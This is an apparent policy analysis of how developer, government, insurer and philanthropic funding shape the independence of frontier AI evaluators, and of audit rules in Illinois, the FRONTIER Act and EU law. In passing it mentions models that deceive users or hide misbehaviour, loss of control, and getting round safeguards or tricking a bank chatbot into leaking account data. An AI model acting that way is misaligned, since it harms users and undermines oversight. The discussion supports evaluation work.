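Philanthropy also explains some of what vendors study and build. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to Irregular came before developers signed the large contracts of 2025. METR, which takes no fees from developers, studies loss of control, the risk that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

Evaluators have also influenced what developers want to buy. According to METR's *Careers*, METR helped propose frontier safety policies, which most major developers have since adopted. If a policy lists a risk because evaluators and their donors worried about it, the developer's later purchases partly reflect those outsiders' priorities.

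The danger of AI-assisted hacking is itself a good explanation for the growth of cybersecurity testing. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that startup founders were impressed by how well frontier models find flaws in software. One company was using the models to replace some of its expensive outside security consultants. The same skill can also help criminals, so governments and donors would want to measure it even if no developer did.

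Developers' plans to sell cyber-defence tools give them another reason to buy hacking tests. Dotan and colleagues also reported that OpenAI held a separate session on its Astra model's cybersecurity skills on the day it released the model. A high score on a hacking test is a warning to the public, but developers can also use it to advertise the model to companies that need to find their own security flaws. They would find it much harder to advertise a high score on a test of emotional dependence.

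These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer removes a risk from its safety policy.

| Main influence on research | Expected effect when a developer drops the risk |
|---|---|
| Developers' purchases | Vendors that sell to that developer cut back, while evaluators with other funding continue |
| Philanthropy | Little changes until donors' priorities do |
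| Scientific interest | Researchers continue while the problem is interesting and they can study it |
| Real danger | Evaluators continue unless evidence suggests that the danger has fallen |

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its safety policy tracks, which created a chance to test these predictions. A researcher could compare how hiring, products and papers on persuasion changed after that date at OpenAI's vendors and at evaluators that don't sell to OpenAI. The comparison would work best for vendors that had already built persuasion tests, since a company that never worked on persuasion had no such work to cut.

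### Which neglected topics would count as evidence

A missing test is weak evidence of developers' influence if the test would be very hard to build. Many societal harms, such as job losses or users' dependence on chatbots, appear only after large numbers of people have used a product for months. A vendor that has a week to test a model before release can't observe them, whoever pays. Developers may also study some of these harms themselves, and universities can study others.

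If vendors neglected developers' internal governance, that would reveal more about developers' influence. An evaluator could check whether managers followed the company's safety policy before a release, what happened to employees' warnings, or how much computing power safety teams received. Consultancies and auditors already have many of the skills for this work, but they need the developer's permission to see the records. The developer also has an obvious reason not to commission an investigation of its own managers.

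OpenAI's first embedded assessments fit this pattern. According to its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, they focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI's leaders keep their safety commitments. Still, this was a first phase, and hidden misbehaviour by models is serious enough that an independent funder might also have started there. Anthropic promised evaluators a broader role that includes checking its commitments, although it later dropped the planned check of its computing budget.

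Unsold proposals would be better evidence of developers' influence on vendors' work than gaps in published research. Suppose a vendor designed a governance review, offered it to four developers and found no buyer, then moved the team to cybersecurity. If a government or foundation would have paid for the review but couldn't get access to the models, a lack of skill or public interest would not explain why it was never done. Vendors rarely publish their unsold proposals, but they could do so once a year without naming the developers that declined or revealing anything about a model.

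## Whether governments, enterprises and insurers can replace developers' money

A vendor that can't sell a test to any developer may find a government, business, insurer or foundation that will pay for it. Money from these organizations would also help the vendor survive losing a developer as a customer. But these organizations often want different tests from the ones developers buy, and only a developer can give access to its unreleased models.

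### What governments buy

The UK's AI Security Institute was an early customer of Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. Contracts Finder (2024), a British government register, records a three-month contract for hacking tests, safeguard analysis and advice. An amendment raised its value from £195,434 to £293,151.

The institute later signed much larger contracts. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records one with the research organisation Rethink Priorities for £5 million, twice the original estimate.

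| Vendor | What the institute bought | Value | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Safeguard research and hacking tests | £128,770 | January to March 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| Pattern Labs (Irregular) | Hacking tests, safeguard analysis, advice | £293,151 | February to April 2024 | Contracts Finder |
| Gray Swan | Private hacking challenges, tests of AI agents' safeguards | £440,000 | June to October 2024 | Contracts Finder |
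| Rethink Priorities | Hacking challenges | £545,000 | December 2024 to September 2025 | Contracts Finder |
| RAND Europe | Experiments on how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks | £692,955 | January to October 2025 | Contracts Finder |
| SpecOps | Simulated company networks for AI agents to attack | £999,600 | March to April 2025 | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5 million | Signed July 2025 | Find a Tender |

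In most of these contracts, the institute bought tests or experiments rather than an assessment of a particular model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes developing an evaluation from conducting it and interpreting the results. A vendor that only develops hacking challenges for the institute doesn't have to please a developer, but it also produces no findings about an unreleased model that it could publish. Government money can therefore keep a vendor in business without giving the public another independent report.

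The institute also pays evaluators indirectly. In October 2024 it signed a £2.3 million contract for Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025). It later offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Some public money goes to government laboratories instead of vendors. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records £10.5 million over four years for a centre at the National Physical Laboratory.

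The European AI Office buys a wider range of work. Its €9.08 million tender has six lots, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and effects on society, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors, including EquiStamp. Over three years, the group will develop threat scenarios and benchmarks and assess frontier models. The tender averages about €500,000 per lot per year, so the six organisations sharing the CBRN lot won't each receive much.

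Such sums still matter to a small nonprofit. SecureBio (2026) called the European work its second major government contract, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American agreement allows orders of up to $3 million, but Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* shows a single order, for $331,800. That is slightly more than SecureBio earned from all its services in 2024. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also hired Analygence to write hacking tests for frontier models. HigherGov, which tracks American government contracts, puts the contract's maximum value at $2.1 million, of which NIST had committed $813,700 about three months into the one-year term.

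Governments spend much less on outside evaluation than the largest developers do. The seven British contracts in the table total about £8.1 million, and Anthropic expects to invest more than that every month in its partnership with Accenture.

### The conditions on public money

A government can also drop a vendor. Gray Swan's first British contract used the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's standard *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services*. The department could end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if Gray Swan embarrassed it. Gray Swan also needed permission to publicise the contract. The notice period hardly mattered because the work lasted only eight weeks, but the rule on embarrassment could make a vendor reluctant to criticise the government's AI policy.

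Other terms help protect a vendor's independence. The department could end the contract if Gray Swan changed owners without its approval, so a developer that bought the company might have lost this customer. The department owned any new material, but Gray Swan could also use it commercially. This reduces the hold-up problem, because the vendor can sell a test to other customers after the government has paid for it. The benefit is smaller for tests that must stay secret, like the private hacking challenges in Gray Swan's second contract.

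Short projects make it hard to keep a permanent team. SpecOps had seven weeks to deliver its simulated networks, and a vendor can't safely hire specialists for years on a contract that short. Competition can also be intense. Rethink Priorities beat 17 other bidders for the £5 million contract, so the institute could easily have found another supplier. But a vendor with rare skills has bargaining power with governments as well as with developers. The department gave Turing Innovations a £160,750 contract for red-teaming with human experts because it believed nobody else could do the work, according to Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*.

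Political pressure is a more serious drawback. The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If a vendor's findings can reach the public only through such an agency, they may stay as private as they would under a developer's confidentiality agreement.

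Governments also have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing, and the centre's agreements with developers are voluntary. An agency that needs a developer's cooperation to get access to the next model may hesitate to publish harsh findings about the current one.

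Finally, governments can narrow vendors' research, as developers can. All seven contracts in the table involve cybersecurity, which developers already pay vendors to test. These contracts are not the institute's only purchases, but a vendor that relied on such work would have little reason to study users' emotional dependence on chatbots or developers' internal governance. The European tender would do more to widen vendors' research.

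### Testing a bank's chatbot and testing a frontier model

Businesses that use AI could become a much larger market than governments. A bank that connects a chatbot to customers' accounts, for example, wants to know whether someone could trick the chatbot into revealing another person's balance. The bank controls the chatbot, so it can show a tester the chatbot's instructions and set up dummy accounts. The underlying model is normally already on sale, so the tester doesn't need access before release.

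Before releasing a frontier model, a developer needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive the people using it. Testers need access to an unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards, and may spend months designing the experiments. An enterprise such as a bank has little reason to pay for this work.

Some skills are useful for testing both frontier models and business products. Gray Swan's experience in getting round a model's safeguards should help it test a bank's chatbot, but SecureBio's knowledge of virology probably wouldn't help with that work. A vendor that wants more business customers may therefore have to hire different people or move its frontier testers to easier, better-paid work. Moving them would make it less dependent on developers, but partly because it would do less frontier testing.

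Suppose a vendor earns $6 million a year from one developer and $2 million elsewhere, so the developer provides 75% of its revenue. If the vendor then sells $4 million of chatbot and agent tests to businesses, its revenue rises to $12 million and the developer's share falls to 50%.

That figure measures the whole company's dependence on the developer, but its frontier-testing team may be more dependent. If the team works only for the developer and other staff do everything else, the team still gets 100% of its income from one customer. Selling $4 million of frontier tests to a government instead would reduce both the company's dependence and the team's, provided the same team did the work.

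| Situation | Developer's share of the company's revenue | Developer's share of the frontier team's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new sales | 75% | 100% |
| $4 million of business sales by other staff | 50% | 100% |
| $4 million of government work by the frontier team | 50% | 60% |

The business sales would help the frontier team only if the company were willing to spend the profits on it. Suppose the team costs $5 million a year and the company makes a 20% profit, or $800,000, on the new sales. That would pay for the team for about two months after the developer leaves, so the team might not survive even though the company probably would.

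Which figure matters more depends on who decides what goes into the report. If the frontier team's leader decides and expects to lose the team along with the contract, the customer's 100% share of the team's revenue matters more. If executives decide and can move staff to other work, the customer's 50% share of the vendor's revenue matters more. For a similar reason, studies of auditors measure a client's importance to partners and offices as well as to whole firms. A vendor that publishes its largest customer's share of its revenue should therefore also publish that customer's share of its frontier team's revenue.

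Even a 50% share is high. To reduce the developer's share to 25%, the limit in the earlier reporting example, the vendor would need $18 million a year from other customers. That limit applied to quasi-rents rather than revenue, so the amount needed could be higher or lower. The vendor would also have to avoid replacing one dominant customer with another. If all its business sales went to a single cloud company that also sold the developer's models, the vendor could lose both customers over a harsh report on the developer.

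Success with business customers can also make a vendor an acquisition target. Promptfoo's many business customers made it less dependent on any one developer for revenue, but OpenAI agreed to buy it.

### Large consultancies and their other business

A large consultancy could easily absorb the loss of a developer's testing fees and still have a financial reason not to criticize the developer's models. Suppose it has $50 billion in revenue and earns $20 million from testing one developer's models, so its fee dependence is only 0.04%. If it also earns $500 million from helping other businesses install those models, a report that discouraged businesses from using them would put at risk 25 times what the testing contract brings in. Accenture has this kind of conflict, since it helps sell Anthropic's models as well as test them.

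A company that works for governments can still have ties to developers. Scale AI, which has sold training data to developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge AI models' chemistry risks. The developers whose models agencies test with DualChem may also buy data from Scale AI.

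A consultancy's ties to developers depend heavily on its other clients. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) announced work on the societal-risks lot of the European tender. A consultancy whose other clients were mostly public bodies would have less to lose from criticising a developer than one that resells that developer's models. Readers judging a consultancy's independence would need to know about its resale agreements, joint products and investments as well as its testing fees.

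### Whether insurers would pay for better assessments

An insurer loses money when an assessor understates a risk it covers, so it has a direct interest in accurate reports. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite a German precedent. After a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. The paper suggests that insurers could similarly charge less to AI companies that undergo credible outside assessments.

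AI is harder to insure than boilers because a flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once, while an exploding boiler damages one business. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that insurers also lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification, but the problem is real. Insurers could help pay for a market in assessments, but they need reliable assessments before they can price the insurance.

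The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, is trying to combine a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents. Its audits are closer to testing a bank's chatbot than to testing a frontier model before release, so they would mainly help vendors that can do both kinds of testing.

The effect on assessors depends on who hires them. In most kinds of certification, the company that wants the certificate pays the auditor. If it can also choose the auditor, it can look for a lenient one, as firms did in the laboratory experiment on supplier audits. An insurer might therefore get more honest reports by choosing the auditor, even if the customer still paid. But an insurer also wants to sell policies, so it has some reason to avoid an auditor that fails too many applicants.

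Insurers care only about the losses they cover. Suppose a developer has a $50 million policy and a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster, and a $1 million assessment would halve that chance. The assessment would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $25 million a year, but the insurer wouldn't buy it because its own expected losses would fall by only $250,000 a year. Insurance is therefore more likely to pay for tests of common, moderate failures than for tests of rare catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie argue that strong liability laws are also necessary to motivate developers to invest in rigorous independent evaluations.

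### Philanthropy and pooled funding

For now, foundations and individual donors are the main substitute for developers' fees. METR's $71 million in new commitments is several times the combined value of the British contracts in the table.

A grant can also be more secure than a government contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a provider can withdraw resources at its own discretion. It treats philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but developers' computing credits as only partly under its control. By that test, a British contract that the government can end without needing a reason gives a vendor less control over its funding than a grant does.

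Grants run out, though, and donors' priorities change. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. They propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

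## Whether legal duties to be assessed strengthen evaluators

A common fund would take the choice of evaluator away from developers, but somebody would have to make them pay into it. The laws, bills and pledges of 2026 mostly tell the developer to hire its own assessor instead. This takes away an option that gives developers much of their bargaining power, which is to release a model with no outside assessment. But requiring an assessment is only one of five powers that affect how independent an assessor can be:

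- requiring an assessment
- choosing the assessor
- setting the fee
- dismissing the assessor
- publishing the result

A government can use the first power and leave the developer with the other four. Gujarat had required plants to buy pollution audits for more than a decade when researchers began their experiment there, yet auditors were still passing plants that exceeded pollution limits.

### The White House accord

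On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company could break its public promise to hire an auditor without breaking the law.

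The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They set no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The order of these deadlines could weaken the auditor's position, because the auditor may sign a contract a month before the developer has settled the standards to be audited. The developer could narrow the audit's scope after the auditor has committed its staff. An auditor that starts early could also help improve the standards, but would later be judging its own advice.

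The short notice may help auditors a little. The dates became public on December 3 and left six companies four weeks to hire from a small pool of qualified firms. But a company in a hurry could name an evaluator it already works with, and OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet the accord. A company could also turn to a large accounting firm. EY, one of the largest, was already advising boards on the accord in November, in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

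The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and no step that Rugaber and colleagues describe requires a company to publish it. Independent directors may be more willing to hear bad news than the managers who built the model, but the public might not learn of it.

### Illinois requires an audit, California and New York do not

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit duty covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work.

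The developer chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee. Latham & Watkins adds that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor can still hope to be rehired, and neither law firm mentions any limit on dismissing an auditor after a harsh report.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firms describe the state's copy differently. Levi and colleagues write that the developer sends the state the redacted version, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) refers to "the audit report" without mentioning redactions. The difference matters because a state official with the full report can tell whether a developer removed embarrassing findings along with its trade secrets.

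The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If skipping the audit counted as a single violation, the fine could be less than a thorough audit costs. Most developers would probably comply anyway, since openly breaking a safety law would hurt them with customers and investors.

The law also gives developers a new reason to want mild reports. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the process. A finding that was merely embarrassing when the assessment was voluntary could now help a state attorney general win a case, which makes the audit more effective but also puts more pressure on the auditor.

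California and New York have enacted similar laws that don't require audits. According to Latham & Watkins, developers there only have to describe how they use third parties. Such a rule can embarrass a developer that uses no outside evaluators, but it doesn't require the developer to hire one.

### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two assessments. A large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

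The rules on choosing and paying the yearly auditor are much the same as in Illinois. The bill says a developer "may" pay its auditor, so an organisation that refuses fees, such as METR, could apparently do the audit. The auditor would have a legal right to see unredacted records and to have access to staff and systems, all of which evaluators now have to negotiate. But the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

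The verifier would have more protection from the developer:

- It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months.
- It decides whether to report more often than that.
- It describes any important limit on its access or scope in the report.
- It has to alert the government within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.
- It can refer a developer's violations to the attorney general.

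Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time matters most, because the developer can't ask for softer wording before the government sees the findings, unless it is shown an earlier draft, which the bill doesn't forbid. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days and has to justify what it removed. Officials who think it removed too much can ask the department to review the redactions. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by comparison, lets Anthropic redact anything not already public.

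The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Unlike the random checks in Gujarat, these assessments would happen only if an official ordered them. They would be more convincing if a different verifier carried them out, but the bill doesn't require that.

The bill has no rule on dismissing an auditor or verifier. A developer could replace a verifier after a harsh report, although the government would already have that report. Requiring the developer to announce the change and let the old verifier respond, as the American rule for company auditors does, would discourage such dismissals.

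The standard verifiers would apply is also vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. Developers could therefore choose the verifier with the easiest methods, unless the department is strict about which ones it approves.

None of this is law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and as of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks had also stalled.

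If the bill passed, it could replace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a clause in the bill would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. Evaluators would then depend on one federal office to write and enforce the rules.

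### European exceptions and published verdicts

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified.

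The second exception is reasonable, since a developer can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available, but it undermines evaluators' bargaining power. Scarcity normally lets sellers ask for more, but here a severe enough shortage releases the buyer from its commitment. A developer could also make a shortage more likely by offering too little money or time, then report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. To prevent this, the AI Office could ask to see the terms the developer offered.

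The FRONTIER Act would instead handle scarcity by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until at least a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If that verifier were still the only one when the duty began, every very large developer would need it, and it could ask for high fees and good terms. But it might not have enough staff to serve them all, and its bargaining power would shrink each time the department licensed another verifier.

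The EU's AI Act itself gives the European Commission a much stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code in some cases. Experts who work for the Commission don't need the developer to hire them again. But the Commission can use this power only in certain circumstances, such as when it lacks the information to judge whether a developer is complying, so these evaluations won't replace routine testing before release.

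Another European law, the Digital Services Act, already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to be audited every year by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited subjects in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform publishes the report, without confidential information, along with its response to any recommendations.

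These rules leave the platform free to dismiss an auditor, but they make dismissals easier to study. A researcher can see which platforms received a negative opinion, which of those then changed auditor, and whether the next opinion was better. Lennox's research on British companies suggests that researchers should also ask what opinion the old auditor would have given if it had stayed.

Illinois would create a similar record for AI developers, because each auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied. The record would take a long time to become useful for statistics. If six developers each published one report a year, researchers would have only 30 after five years.

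| Rule | Who requires it | Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the assessor | Who publishes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody; the companies volunteered | The company | No announced duty to publish |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The state | The developer | The developer, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | The federal government | The developer | The developer, with redactions |
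| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | The federal government | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | The developer, with redactions that officials can review |
| EU code of practice | The developer agrees to it by signing | The developer | Mostly the developer |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| EU Digital Services Act | The EU | The platform | The platform, without confidential information |

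### A duty to buy an audit may not raise fees

A legal minimum could stop large buyers from keeping the price down by buying less. In the earlier oligopsony example, a law that made developers buy 120 weeks of testing instead of 100 would raise the price from $100,000 to about $110,000 a week and increase vendors' total income from $10 million to $13.2 million.

But none of these American rules sets a minimum number of weeks. A developer required to buy one audit a year could comply by buying a cheap, quick one, as many plants in Gujarat did. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require competent auditors who follow accepted standards. This should exclude the worst audits, but such standards barely exist yet for frontier AI.

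The new demand may also go mostly to other firms. An audit of whether a company followed its own procedures is close to what accounting firms already do. The FRONTIER Act would let an auditor qualify through experience employing or contracting with AI safety experts, so an accounting firm could win the contract and hire a specialist such as Apollo Research for the technical part. The specialist would then have the accounting firm as its customer and depend somewhat less on the developer, but a few accounting firms could become powerful buyers themselves.

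### More honest reports or an easier choice of lenient ones

Without a duty to be assessed, a developer that dislikes a report can hire another evaluator or stop using outside evaluators. Suppose the 30% added chance of losing a client in the earlier reporting example consists of 20 percentage points for being replaced and 10 for the developer ending outside evaluation. A legal duty removes the 10 points. A client can then provide up to 33% of the evaluator's quasi-rents, rather than 25%, before honesty stops paying.

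That improvement disappears if the law attracts lenient competitors. If they make replacement twice as likely, the added chance of losing the client rises to 40% and the limit falls to 20%, which would put the vendor under more pressure than before the law.

Licensing could do much more for honesty by giving verifiers a reason to report problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

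Suppose that all of a verifier's business requires the licence, that a suppressed finding has a 20% chance of exposure, and that exposure always leads to revocation. Suppression then has an expected cost of 20% of the verifier's total quasi-rents, because revocation would lose it every client, including the lenient one. Honesty costs 30% of the lenient client's share, so honesty is the better choice as long as that client provides less than 67% of the total. A verifier with two equal clients would be honest. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the limit would be 33%, and the same verifier would do better by staying silent.

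A duty to buy assessments also doesn't create more developers. If six very large developers each hired one verifier and three verifiers shared the work equally, each verifier would have two clients. With six verifiers, each would have one, and honesty would cost it 30% of its quasi-rents while suppression would cost 20%. New competitors could therefore make honest verifiers more dependent on their clients, even if none of the newcomers were lenient. A verifier with plenty of other work would be less dependent, but the bill also requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, so that work would probably have to come from outside the industry.

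The threat of losing their licence would have to be the main pressure on verifiers to be strict, because the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries that a verifier caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need unusually strong evidence. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with it, verifiers would have little of the fear of lawsuits that may keep American auditors strict, so the Commerce Department would need to inspect them as actively as Norway's regulator inspects auditors.

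A regulator that has licensed only two or three verifiers may hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so could leave developers unable to comply. Verifiers that know this have less reason to fear revocation. If they do fear it, they could protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for officials to see which ones were serious.

### Too few people to do the work

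If six developers counted as very large, the FRONTIER Act would require at least six audits and twelve verifier reports a year. METR spent eleven weeks on its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, only one of the subjects a verifier would have to cover. Existing evaluators could not do all the required work soon, even if they stopped everything else.

Some specialists who now look for unexpected dangers in new models might switch to checking whether developers follow their procedures, because a legal duty to be assessed guarantees that somebody will pay for those checks. Developers might also cut back on voluntary testing once they have a legally required report to show. The public would then get more assessments but perhaps fewer of the open-ended tests that are most likely to find something new.

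The FRONTIER Act at least provides for monitoring of these problems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers hold licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Verifiers would also have to disclose their funding sources and revenue to the department. If the department shared those figures, the Government Accountability Office could measure how much each verifier depends on its largest client.
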